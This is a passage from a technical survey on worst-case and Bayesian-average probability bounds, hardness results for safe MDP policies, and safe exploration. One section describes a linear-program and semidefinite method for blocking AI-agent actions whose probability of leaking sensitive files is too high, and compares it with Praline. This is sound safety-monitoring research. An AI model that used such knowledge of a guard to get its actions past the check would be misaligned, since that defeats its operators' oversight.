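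The three events at a vertex never overlap and their probabilities add up to 1, so every outcome with positive probability gives each vertex exactly one color. Such an outcome is a valid coloring. Conversely, if a valid coloring exists, rotating its colors produces two more, and choosing one of the three with equal probability gives all the stated probabilities. The probabilities are therefore consistent exactly when the graph has a three-coloring.

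Finding either end of the range for the probability that at least one event occurs is NP-hard once the input includes the probabilities of some pairs of events. Kaski and colleagues show that this holds even when the input is certain to be consistent, meaning that some joint distribution matches it. Knowing that the probabilities were measured in a real system, which must have some joint distribution, therefore doesn't remove the difficulty.

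Knowing which faults can occur together can narrow the range of possible probabilities but make it harder to compute. Suppose five faults are arranged in a ring, each with probability 0.2. With no other information, the chance of at least one fault lies between 0.2 and 1. If neighboring faults never occur together, at most two faults can occur at once. The average number of faults is 1, so the chance of at least one fault is at least 0.5. For a large, irregular graph of forbidden pairs, finding this lower limit amounts to solving an NP-hard coloring problem. Finding the upper limit, which matters more for safety, is also hard, by a reduction from the clique problem.

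### Systems with an easy worst case

If an extra fault can never prevent a failure, and engineers can list every minimal combination of events that causes one, the linear program needs only one unknown per combination, the probability assigned to it. The program maximizes the sum of these probabilities. The sum cannot exceed 1, and the combinations that include a given event cannot have a total probability greater than that event's known probability.

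The worst case can be easy to compute even when the list is too long to write out. *Polynomial algorithms for estimating network reliability* (Zemel, 1982) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the best possible bounds on a system's reliability exactly when one can find the set with the lowest total weight in a family of sets determined by the system.

Suppose, for example, that each link in a computer network works with a known probability, and the network fails if some machines can no longer reach the others. A network can have exponentially many cuts (sets of links whose loss disconnects it), but finding the cut with the lowest total weight is a standard easy problem, so the worst-case reliability can be computed in polynomial time. In one small network from *Polynomial-time algorithms for Multimarginal Optimal Transport problems with structure* (2020), the chance of staying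 connected is 40% in the worst case, about 60% if links fail independently, and 90% in the best case.

The computation can also be manageable when the events have few connections between them. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) replaces the single distribution over all the variables with small ones over overlapping groups, and requires them to agree where they overlap. If thirty events form a chain and every stated probability concerns one event or two neighbors, 29 tables of four numbers are enough to check consistency, which means 116 unknowns instead of about a billion. The method works when the constraints have small treewidth, meaning roughly that they connect the variables in a pattern close to a tree.

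### What independence saves and what it hides

If the events are independent, the probability of each outcome is a product of known numbers and there is nothing left to optimize. But for the networks above, computing the exact reliability with independent links is NP-hard, although the worst case is easy to compute. A computer can still estimate the probability of failure by quickly simulating the independent events many times and counting the failures. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of the estimate is at most 0.005, however many events there are.

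Assuming independence can understate the true risk by an amount that depends on the kind of failure. When failure means that at least one event occurs, *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2009) proves that the worst-case probability is at most $e/(e-1)\approx1.58$ times the probability under independence. The ratio approaches this limit for $n$ events of probability $1/n$ each as $n$ grows. If the events never overlap, one of them is certain to occur, while independence gives a probability that falls towards 0.63. The same bound holds for any expected loss where an additional event adds less when more events have already occurred.

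Pairwise independence, where every two events are independent, is a weaker assumption than full independence, but it can be just as misleading. Ramachandra (2026) proves in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* that, for costs of this kind with four events or fewer, the worst case with arbitrary correlations is at most 4/3 of the worst case with pairwise independence. The ratio can rise back to 1.58 as the number of events grows.

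No such factor exists when a failure requires several events together. If three safety checks each miss a fault with probability 0.01 and are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a million. If they all miss the same faults, the chance is one in a hundred, 10,000 times as high. Wrongly assuming independence is more dangerous in this case because engineers are tempted to multiply the small failure probabilities of redundant safeguards.

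Partial knowledge of correlations can rule out the probability calculated by assuming independence. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy medical example. A patient with chest pain has a 3% chance of an abnormal heart trace and a 2% chance of a high level of troponin, a blood marker. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.06%. But if 90% of these patients with high troponin also have an abnormal trace, the chance of both is 1.8%. In the full example, assuming independence gives a 0.07% chance of heart disease, but the supplied probabilities imply a chance between 1.5% and 2.1%.

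### An application to AI agents

Solko-Breslin and colleagues apply the linear program to the actions of AI agents. In their main example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with a second and sends out the result. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. The result is sensitive if the second file is sensitive, or if the first file is sensitive and the redaction fails.

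If the events are independent, the probability is $0.09+0.2-0.09\times0.2=0.272$. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not, so the probability rises to $0.1+0.2=0.30$. The exact program has six yes-or-no variables, including the intermediate files, and 64 unknowns, one for each combination of their values. Its constraints set all but eight of the unknowns to zero, because the three basic facts determine the other three variables.

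For longer sequences of actions, they replace the exact program with a semidefinite relaxation. Instead of the whole distribution, it keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. It arranges these in a matrix

$$M=\mathbb{E}\left[\begin{pmatrix}1\\x\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\x\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\right].$$

For any vector $z$, $z^\top Mz$ is the average of a square, so it cannot be negative. A matrix with this property is positive semidefinite, and algorithms can optimize over such matrices in polynomial time. The logical rules become linear equations once each step has at most two inputs. For instance, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B minus the probability of both. With 30 facts, the matrix has 496 distinct entries.

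Every joint distribution produces a matrix that meets these conditions, so the maximum over matrices is never below the exact worst case. It can be higher because some matrices meet the conditions but don't come from any joint distribution. For example, suppose three events each have probability 1/2. In any outcome, either at least two of them occur or at least two don't, so if a pair is chosen at random, the probability that exactly one of the two occurs is at most 2/3. The matrix conditions allow that probability to be 3/4.

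The published constraints are looser still because they do not require the pair probabilities to be nonnegative. For the two messages, they allow a probability of about −0.10 that both are confidential, which raises the bound from 0.70 to 0.80. Adding the Fréchet bounds for each pair, which are linear, would remove this error.

The relaxation's bound was much tighter in experiments than that example suggests. Solko-Breslin and colleagues used recorded agent actions from two benchmarks, Intercode and ATBench, and generated the classifier and redaction probabilities at random. They compared the relaxation with the exact program at risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The relaxation blocked everything the exact program blocked, because it is an upper bound. It blocked more only on ATBench at a limit of 0.8, where 1.7% of its blocks were unnecessary.

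These figures measure how often the bound and the exact risk lead to the same verdict, not how close the two numbers are. A bound of 0.45 on an exact risk of 0.30 would count as perfect agreement at all three limits. The comparison also excluded every case with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact program was too slow for them.

The main competitor was Praline, the system that Wang and colleagues built, which computes bounds and then refines them. The table gives average running times, with a cutoff of 15 seconds per case:

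| Test cases | Semidefinite relaxation | Praline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercode | 0.22 s | 1.02 s |
| ATBench | 0.30 s | 7.23 s |
| Information leaks in cryptographic software | 1.93 s | 0.33 s |

The cryptographic cases had larger graphs and came with information about correlations, which adds constraints to the relaxation.

A simulation that assumed independence and drew each input probability at random from its permitted range caught only 60% of the violations on Intercode at a limit of 0.2. Both choices contributed to the misses. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues used the top of each range instead of a random draw, the simulation caught between 83% and 96%, depending on the limit.

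Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. In another test, the files' sensitivities were specified as positively correlated and the redaction failures as independent. When events tend to occur together, it is less likely that at least one will occur, so the true worst-case probability fell. At a limit of 0.2, 39% of the simulation's blocks were unnecessary, compared with 2% for the relaxation, which took the correlations into account.

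Over long sequences of actions, the worst-case bound can rise to 1 even if each probability is small. If an agent merges 20 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.05, the worst-case probability of exposure is 1, compared with 0.64 if the files are independent. A better algorithm would not lower the bound, because 1 is the exact worst case when nothing is known about the correlations. If the engineers established that the files fall into four groups of five, with the files in each group either all sensitive or all harmless, the worst case would drop to 0.20.

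## Averaging over a belief instead of taking the worst case

An engineer who has a belief $b$ about the dynamics can score a policy by its average safety probability:

$$\bar\sigma(\pi)=\int \sigma(\pi,P)\,b(dP).$$

This criterion is fully probabilistic. The safety probability $\sigma(\pi,P)$ averages over the random outcomes of a run under each kernel $P$, and the integral averages over uncertainty about which kernel is true. For anyone who accepts the belief, $\bar\sigma(\pi)$ is the probability that the next run will be safe.

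If the belief covers a finite list of kernels, the integral is a weighted sum. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) surveys this case, in which one kernel from the list applies throughout the run and the controller never sees which.

### From a minimum to an integral

For a fixed policy, the safety probability is a sum over all safe paths, and each path contributes a product of transition probabilities. An adversary has to pick one kernel that minimizes the whole sum. This is difficult with shared uncertainty, because a change that lowers one product may raise another. Averaging over a belief requires no such search over kernels. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so we can average each product separately and add the results.

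In the example of the two chemical containers, the fire probability is the sum of $p(s)p(s')$ over all ordered pairs of types that react, where $p$ is the unknown mix of the stock. Take as the belief a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every mix of the $n$ types equally likely. A Dirichlet belief works like a table of counts. Here each type starts with a count of 1, each observed container adds 1 to the count of its type, and the probability of a type is its share of the total. The first container therefore holds type $s$ with probability $1/n$. After that observation the total is $n+1$, so the second container holds a different type $s'$ with probability $1/(n+1)$. For two different types,

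$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(s)\,p(s')\big]=\frac{1}{n(n+1)} .$$

If $m$ pairs react, each can occur in two orders, and the average fire probability is

$$\frac{2m}{n(n+1)} .$$

The four types a, b, c and d, whose reactions form a triangle with a tail, have four reacting pairs, so the average is $8/20=0.4$. Computing this average only requires counting the edges, whereas the worst case, 2/3, depended on the largest clique.

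The average also contains less information. If the four reacting pairs formed a square instead of a triangle with a tail, the average would still be 0.4, but the worst case would fall to 1/2.

For the two bridges with a shared wind, a uniform belief between 0 and 0.1 gives

$$\frac{1}{0.1}\int_0^{0.1}\big(0.9+0.1w-w^2\big)\,dw\;\approx\;0.9017 .$$

The worst case is 0.90, so the two criteria nearly agree. Giving each bridge its own wind lowers the worst case to 0.81 but changes the average only to $0.95^2=0.9025$. The criteria can still lead to different decisions. If the robot only has to reach the island, the first bridge is safe with probability 0.95 on average and 0.90 in the worst case, while the ferry is safe with probability 0.93, so the bridge is better on average but the ferry is better in the worst case.

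### Estimating the average by simulation

Over a long horizon there are far too many paths to add up, but simulation can estimate the average, as it can for a network with independent links. In each run, the computer draws a kernel from the belief, keeps it until the end, simulates the policy and records a 1 if the run was safe and a 0 if it was not. The probability of recording a 1 is exactly $\bar\sigma(\pi)$. Hoeffding's inequality, which Raskin gives in its general form, limits how far the mean $\hat\sigma$ of $N$ independent runs can stray:

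$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\sigma-\bar\sigma(\pi)|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\;\le\;2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

To make the right-hand side at most $\delta$, we need

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, the formula gives about 38,000 runs. Raising the confidence to 99.99% adds only about 11,500 runs, but halving the error quadruples the total. The number of runs does not depend on how many states or unknowns the system has, although each run may take longer in a larger system.

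The computer has to draw a new kernel for each run and keep it fixed until the run ends. If it drew a new mix for the second container, it would give a fire probability of 0.5 instead of 0.4.

The same simulation cannot replace a worst-case calculation, because the worst kernels may be extremely improbable under the belief. With 100 types of chemical and a uniform belief, the chance that a particular ten of them make up 90% of the stock is below $10^{-78}$. If those ten form the largest clique, the computer will practically never draw a mix close to the worst one.

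Measuring very rare failures also takes many runs. An error of 0.01 is useless if the failure probability must be below one in a million. If none of $N$ runs fails, an engineer can rule out a failure probability of $q$ or more with 99.9% confidence once $(1-q)^N\le0.001$. This takes about $6.9/q$ runs, or 6.9 million in this case. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that probability takes about 100 million runs.

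### Drawing from the belief

Each of the 38,000 runs requires a separate draw from the belief. Drawing is easy for a Dirichlet belief, because observations only change its counts. For other beliefs, drawing from the posterior can be the hardest step.

The simplest general method is rejection sampling. The computer draws a candidate from the prior, simulates data from it, and keeps it only if the simulated data match the real data. With a uniform prior on the wind and 50 clean crossings as the data, the computer keeps about one candidate in five. But if the data are the results of 100 trials, each about as predictable as a coin toss, it keeps about one in $10^{30}$.

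A cleverer algorithm can often do better, but not always. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, prove that for some problems every algorithm needs more than polynomial time to sample from the posterior, even though sampling from the prior is fast. Their proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, which is the most basic assumption of cryptography. Such functions make posterior sampling hard because, if the unknown is $x$ and the data are $f(x)$, sampling from the posterior means finding an input that produces the observed output. Under a stronger assumption, Gupta and colleagues show that rejection sampling is essentially the best possible method for some problems.

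*Measuring the Hardness of Stochastic Sampling on Bayesian Networks with Deterministic Causalities* (Yu and van Engelen, 2012) starts from the fact that even approximate Bayesian inference is NP-hard.

These results concern the hardest instances, and even in those, part of the task can remain easy. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) explains that an algorithm can sample correctly within any small neighborhood in polynomial time. But when plausible values form several distant clusters, an algorithm may get stuck early in one of them. A safety analysis could then omit a whole class of plausible dynamics without any warning in the results.

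### Choosing a policy

Averaging makes it much easier to evaluate a policy but not to find the best one. Finding the best policy is hard in different ways depending on whether the policy can learn during the run.

Suppose first that the policy may depend only on the current state and the step number. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, study this problem for the treatment of blood pressure and cholesterol, where published models of cardiovascular risk conflict. They look for the treatment policy with the best weighted average over the models, and show that finding it is at least NP-hard. (The 3-SAT construction with one kernel per clause proves this too, since the average over the clauses is 1 only if the policy is safe under every one of them.)

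The backward recursion fails because a state's value now depends on which model is true, and reaching the state is evidence about that. Suppose two models are equally likely at the start, and the system reaches a certain state with probability 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second. In that state, one action is safe with probability 1 under the first model and 0.2 under the second, while another is safe with probability 0.7 under both. With equal weights, the first action averages 0.6 and looks worse. But once the system has reached this state, the first model is nine times as likely as the second, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 and the first action averages 0.92.

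*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024) corrects an earlier algorithm that used the initial weights everywhere. The new method calculates how likely each combination of model and state is under the current policy, uses these probabilities as weights in a backward pass, and repeats. No pass makes the policy worse, but the process can stop at a local optimum. Integer programming can find the global optimum, though only for small problems.

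Gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in small steps, have a similar limitation. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) shows how to use sampled runs to estimate the gradient of the probability that a whole run stays safe. If each run uses dynamics newly drawn from the belief, the same kind of estimate can improve the safety probability averaged over the belief.

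A policy that learns can do better, and in principle the backward recursion can find the best one. The trick is to treat the belief as part of the state. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, describe the resulting model, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its dynamics are fully known, because the belief determines the probability of each next state and Bayes' rule determines the next belief $b'$. For a safe state before the horizon, the recursion is

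$$V_t(s,b)=\max_a\sum_{s'}\bar P_b(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}(s',b'),$$

where $\bar P_b$ is the average kernel under $b$.

Averaging over a belief requires planning over an enormous number of states. According to *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025), the number of reachable beliefs grows exponentially with time if any state can follow any other. With two actions and ten possible next states, there are about $10^{13}$ possible histories after ten steps. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a shortcut that freezes the belief during planning, but this ignores what the controller will learn.

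Raskin reports that approximating the best average success probability is NP-hard even with just two kernels. With longer lists, deciding whether some policy has an average of exactly 1 is PSPACE-complete. This question has the same answer under averaging as under the worst case, because if every kernel on a finite list has positive weight, the average can be 1 only if the policy is certain to succeed under each of them.

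The problem becomes easier once the controller has identified the true kernel, because only an ordinary MDP remains. Arumugam and Singh measure the difficulty of planning by the largest number of steps this identification can take. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) uses a similar idea in an algorithm that approximates the best average to any accuracy.

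The paper illustrates this with a deck of three cards, two of which are the same. A player draws cards, returning each one to the deck, and then guesses whether card 1 or card 2 is the duplicate. If the player initially assigns probability 3/4 to card 2 being the duplicate, drawing card 2 raises it to 6/7 and drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5. After many draws, one of the two possibilities is almost certainly very improbable. The algorithm then discards it, which changes the best average by no more than the probability it still had. Repeating this eventually leaves a single kernel. The algorithm can still take a very long time because it has to explore many sequences of observations.

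Practical planners explore only some of the possible futures. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) uses a tree search for tasks that include staying safe. From the current state and belief, the planner simulates many futures, each with a kernel drawn from the belief, and concentrates on the actions that have done well so far. It ends a simulated future with a value of 0 as soon as the task can no longer succeed. In the paper's experiments, this method completed tasks more reliably and with less data than methods that learn without a model.

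Planning is hard, so these shortcuts may miss a better policy. The chosen policy's final score is still reliable, because an engineer can always evaluate that policy with 38,000 new runs. Comparing many policies also takes surprisingly few simulated draws. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of policies in Hoeffding's formula shows that about 385,000 runs per policy, with the same random draws reused for every policy, would estimate the scores of all $2^{100}$ stationary deterministic policies of an MDP with 100 states and two actions to within 0.01, but no computer can simulate that many policies.

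### The least favorable belief

Bordais and Raskin prove a close connection between averages and worst cases. For a finite list of kernels, the best worst-case value equals the lowest value that the best average can take under any belief:

$$\sup_\pi\min_{P}\sigma(\pi,P)=\inf_b\,\sup_\pi\,\bar\sigma_b(\pi).$$

Suppose the wind at the two side-by-side bridges is either 0 or 0.1. If the belief gives each wind a probability of 1/2, both bridges have an average of 0.95. Under any other belief, one bridge has a higher average, so 0.95 is the lowest the better bridge's average can be. The robot gets the same guarantee by tossing a fair coin to choose a bridge.

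Although the two values are equal, a policy that is optimal for the least favorable belief may not be optimal in the worst case. Under the even belief, always taking the first bridge does as well on average as tossing a coin, but it guarantees only 0.90. The robot never needs to randomize to maximize its average, even when randomizing would improve its guarantee.

### Dependence on the prior

The most common objection to averaging is that the answer depends on a prior that may have little evidence behind it. Even requiring the prior to treat all types of chemical alike doesn't determine which prior to use. The uniform Dirichlet belief gives each type a starting count of 1, but a count of 0.1 or 10 for every type would also treat them alike. A low starting count means that the stock is probably mostly one type, and a high one means that the types are probably well mixed. The table shows the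 average fire probability for the four types, first without data and then after engineers have opened some containers and found 70% of type a and 10% of each of the others.

| Starting count per type | No data | 100 containers | 1,000 containers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The usual reply is that the choice of prior matters less as data accumulate, and the table supports this. Bordais and Raskin also prove that a change in the belief can change the best average by at most the total variation distance between the two beliefs, which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one belief into the other. Often the average changes far less. Fifty clean crossings of the first bridge move about half of the probability in a uniform belief about the wind, but they change the average for the two bridges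 only from 0.9017 to 0.9012.

This reply is weakest for rare failures. Suppose two engineers who know nothing about a bridge both start with a count of 1 for safe crossings, but for falls one starts with a count of 1 and the other with 0.1. After 1,000 crossings without a fall, the first puts the probability of a fall on the next crossing at about 1 in 1,000, and the second at about 1 in 10,000. More safe crossings lower both figures, but their ratio stays close to ten. The limit based on total variation doesn't help here, because moving 1% of the belief to disastrous dynamics can lower the average by 0.01. If the failure probability must be below 0.001, that change is ten times the limit.

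### Quantities with no credible likelihood

A more basic objection is that some unknowns, like the mass of the car discussed earlier, should not have a probability distribution at all. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) applies this objection to a drone whose mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms. Its method averages over the wind, for which weather data can supply probabilities, and takes the worst case over the mass.

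The probabilities from a uniform distribution depend on which quantity is assumed to be uniform. In the engineers' model, the effect of a push on the drone's speed is proportional to one divided by its mass. The drone has a 50% chance of being lighter than 1 kilogram if its mass is uniform over its range, but a 62.5% chance if the effect of a push is uniform instead. The engineers know nothing that favors either assumption, so choosing a uniform distribution is not a neutral way to fill the gap in their knowledge.

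Bordais and Raskin's theorem shows that, with a finite list of possible masses, guarding against the worst one gives the same value as averaging under the least favorable belief. A defender of averaging can argue from this that worst-case engineers also have a prior, a very pessimistic one, and so do not avoid the problem. But the least favorable belief depends on the task. It might put most of its probability on a heavy drone when the task is to stop quickly, and on a light one when the task is to hold steady in a gust. A real belief about the drone's mass would not change with the task, so the theorem does not show that worst-case engineers hold such beliefs. The objection to averaging seems right for a quantity like this mass, at least until someone weighs the drone or collects data on similar ones.

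### An average of 0.99

Averaging can hide a serious danger even when the belief is well founded. Suppose one policy is certain to be safe under 99% of the possible dynamics and certain to fail under the other 1%, while another is safe with probability 0.99 under all of them. Both policies have an average safety probability of 0.99.

An average does put some limit on the danger. A kernel with weight $b(P)$ contributes $b(P)$ times its failure probability to the average failure probability, so

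$$1-\sigma(\pi,P)\;\le\;\frac{1-\bar\sigma(\pi)}{b(P)} .$$

Bordais and Raskin use this bound to connect averages near 1 with worst cases near 1. If a kernel has a weight of 1%, an average safety probability of 0.99 guarantees nothing about safety under that kernel. Guaranteeing a safety probability of 0.99 under it requires an average of 0.9999.

The two policies are equally risky on a single trip. The first has an advantage, though, because a test that identified the dangerous 1% in advance would remove all of its risk, and no test could do that for the second.

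But if a fleet of robots all face the same unknown dynamics, the first policy has a 1% chance of losing every robot, while the second loses about 1% of them. An operator who considers the first risk much worse needs a different criterion, such as a percentile one, which limits the share of possible dynamics under which a policy is not safe enough.

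## Safe exploration under a Bayesian belief

An agent can narrow its belief about the dynamics by trying things out. Exploration algorithms encourage this by adding a bonus to the reward for visiting states and actions that the agent knows little about. Many come with proofs that the agent learns quickly, but the proofs usually assume that the system is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, so no mistake is permanent. The assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash while learning to fly, because no policy gets it back in the air after a crash.

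*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) proposed a way to explore systems that are not ergodic. Robust methods such as Nilim and El Ghaoui's let an adversary choose the dynamics. Moldovan and Abbeel saw no way to use such a method to limit danger while the agent pursued a different goal, such as gathering information, so they replaced the adversary with a Bayesian belief about the dynamics.

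A Bayesian belief can link the unknowns at different states. Most earlier work treated them as independent to make computation easier, but under that assumption the agent can learn about a dangerous state only by visiting it.

### Being able to come home

The agent starts at a home state $s_0$ and follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$. At a random recall time $T$, for instance when fuel runs low, it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy satisfies

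$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim b}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_{P}\big[\text{the agent gets home from } s_T \text{ using } \pi_r\big]\Big]\;\ge\;\delta ,$$

where $b$ is the belief, $s_T$ is the state at the recall, and the probability covers the outbound trip, the recall time and the return. Here $\delta$ is the required level of safety, so a higher $\delta$ is stricter. Moldovan and Abbeel assume that a recall comes with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, which gives the agent about 100 steps on average when $\gamma=0.99$.

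Returnability, the ability to get home, is a stricter requirement than survival. A rover at the bottom of a crater may be undamaged but unable to climb out. If unsafe states are absorbing, an agent that enters one never gets home, so a $\delta$-safe policy avoids them with probability at least $\delta$ on the way out and back. But this probability is averaged over the belief, so a $\delta$-safe policy can still be certain to fail under some dynamics.

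### Simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three definitions that look more natural.

Labeling certain states and actions as safe and confining the agent to them can fail, because danger can depend on how often the agent does something. In one example, two policies take the same action from the start and visit the same state. One then moves back and forth harmlessly and is safe at level 0.8. The other keeps repeating a risky action and is certain to fall into a trap eventually.

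The definition puts the choice of the return policy $\pi_r$ before the average over dynamics because a way home can exist under every possible model without the agent knowing which way it is. Suppose the agent can step to a place with two exits. Under one model the upper exit leads home and the lower one is a trap, and under a second, equally likely model the exits are swapped. This step would meet the requirement that some way home exist under each model, but any return policy works with probability 1/2.

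Replacing the belief with its mean gives an ordinary MDP, but it can overestimate the probability of recovery. Suppose a robot has dropped down a ledge, and its belief assigns probability 0.8 to being able to climb back. Either it can climb the ledge every time or it never can, so the true probability that it gets back up is 0.8, however often it tries. The mean dynamics instead treat each attempt as independent, with a 0.8 probability of success, so a robot that keeps trying eventually gets up with probability 1.

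### Checking a policy is NP-hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove hardness by a reduction from 3-SAT. Their 2011 workshop version used the Hamiltonian path problem instead. A 3-SAT formula has $n$ variables and $m$ clauses of three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The agent's home is a state $D$, from which it can move to a state $S$. The way back from $S$ to $D$ passes through the clauses in order. At each clause, the agent chooses one of three states, one for each literal, and is stuck there forever unless that literal is true.

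The unknown dynamics are the truth values of the variables, and the belief makes all $2^n$ assignments equally likely. One outbound policy goes to $S$ and waits there for the recall. A return policy must pick one literal from each clause, and it succeeds when all the chosen literals are true. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agent can pick a literal from each clause that this assignment makes true, so it gets home with probability at least $2^{-n}$. If no assignment satisfies the formula, every selection includes some variable and its negation, so the agent never gets home. This outbound policy is therefore $\delta$-safe at $\delta=2^{-n}$ exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

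Moldovan and Abbeel state the theorem as the hardness of deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists. In the construction they describe, one always exists, because the agent can stay at $D$. The construction directly proves that checking whether a policy that leaves $D$ is $\delta$-safe is NP-hard. The theorem as stated follows if the agent must leave $D$ at the first step and can be recalled only after that.

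Shared uncertainty again makes the problem hard, since one variable can appear in many clauses. If each state had its own independent truth value, every route home would succeed with probability $2^{-m}$, so there would be no better route to search for.

Simulation can estimate a policy's average success with little compute, but only to within an error such as 0.01. The problem is still hard because the reduction requires distinguishing a probability of 0 from one that may be as small as $2^{-n}$. With 100 variables, that would take about $10^{31}$ runs for each return policy, and there are $3^m$ routes to choose from.

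The reduction also doesn't show that the problem is hard at practical safety levels. A route whose literals involve $k$ different variables succeeds with probability $2^{-k}$ if the literals don't conflict, so only routes with six variables or fewer have more than a 1% chance of success. A computer can check all sets of six variables in polynomial time. A more discouraging result for practical levels is that approximating the best average is NP-hard with just two kernels, because finding a good return policy is a problem of that kind.

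### Mean dynamics with a penalty

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the hard computation by using a lower bound on the probability of returning to the start state. They compute the bound from the mean dynamics, subtracting a penalty wherever the dynamics are uncertain.

Fix a return policy. Let $V^P(s)$ be the probability of getting home from $s$ under the kernel $P$, let $\bar V(s)$ be its average over the belief, and let $p$ be the mean kernel. If the policy takes action $a$ in a state $s$ other than home, then

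$$\bar V(s)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}\big[P(s,a,s')\,V^P(s')\big]
=\sum_{s'}p(s,a,s')\,\bar V(s')+\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}\big[(P(s,a,s')-p(s,a,s'))\,V^P(s')\big].$$

The first sum on the right is what one would calculate from the mean dynamics. The second is a sum of covariances, and it is negative when the dynamics that make a next state likely also make that state bad. This happens at the ledge, where the robot remains at the bottom after an attempt exactly when it can never get up.

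The covariances are hard to compute because $V^P$ depends on the whole kernel. But $V^P$ is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the product inside the last expectation can never be lower than $\min(0,P-p)$. Therefore

$$\bar V(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}p(s,a,s')\,\bar V(s')+\sigma(s,a),\qquad
\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(0,\,P(s,a,s')-p(s,a,s')\big)\big].$$

Applying this inequality at every step of the way home gives the bound, which is the value of an ordinary MDP with known dynamics $p$, a reward of 1 for getting home, and a penalty of $|\sigma(s,a)|$ at each step before that.

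The penalty equals half of the average $L_1$ distance between the true next-state probabilities and their mean. Similarly, an adversary restricted to an $L_1$ ball can move probability equal to half the ball's radius from the best successor to the worst. The method therefore brings back a kind of adversary at each state, with a budget set by the spread of the belief.

At the ledge, the penalty for each attempt is $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$. Under the mean dynamics the robot needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is $1.25\times0.32=0.40$. The mean dynamics alone gave a probability of 1, and subtracting the penalty lowers this to a bound of 0.60. The true probability is 0.80.

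The bound puts the chance of failure at 0.40, twice the true chance of 0.20. It is also double the true chance for any other probability of climbing the ledge. Half of the penalty allows for the top of the ledge having a lower value under the dynamics that let the robot reach it. If the top is home, its value is 1 under all dynamics, so that half is unnecessary.

### Planning in two steps

The bound splits the problem into two parts that are easy to solve.

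1. Find the return policy with the highest bound by solving an ordinary MDP. This gives a number $v^*(s)$ for each state, a lower bound on the average probability of getting home from there.
2. Find the outbound policy that collects the largest exploration bonus, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big((1-\gamma)\,v^*(s_t)+\gamma\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\;\ge\;\delta .$$

The factor $\gamma^t(1-\gamma)$ is the probability that the recall happens at step $t$. The penalty appears again because the dynamics are also unknown on the outbound trip. Linear programming solves both problems in polynomial time. Every policy that satisfies the constraint is $\delta$-safe, but the constraint excludes some $\delta$-safe policies, so the agent may explore less than it safely could.

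The optimal outbound policy often randomizes, which sometimes produced aimless random walks in experiments. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore have the agent take the safest of the actions the policy proposes. The agent then updates its belief and solves both problems again.

To solve them, the agent uses only the mean and spread of each transition, which keeps the computation easy even when the unknowns are shared. The agent uses the links between states when it updates its belief. If it sees the height of a distant rock, it learns about every move onto or off that rock without making any of them.

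Replanning weakens the guarantee over a long exploration. In the published pseudocode, the agent's current position becomes the new home each time it plans, so $\delta$ limits only the risk of each individual plan. An agent that took 35 separate risks, each with a 0.98 chance of leaving it able to return, would have less than a 50% chance of remaining able to return after all of them.

### The grid and Mars experiments

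Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on grids in which every square has an unknown height from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. In one layout, moving east exposes the agent to a drop, and it can return for four of the five possible heights of an unseen square. The move is therefore safe with probability 0.8, but the agent made it only when $\delta$ was 0.6 or less. The allowed risk had to be at least 0.4, twice the true risk of 0.2, which is the same factor as at the ledge.

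On randomly generated grids, agents with the safety constraint uncovered more of the map than agents without it, because an unconstrained agent heads wherever it expects to gain the most information and soon falls into a pit.

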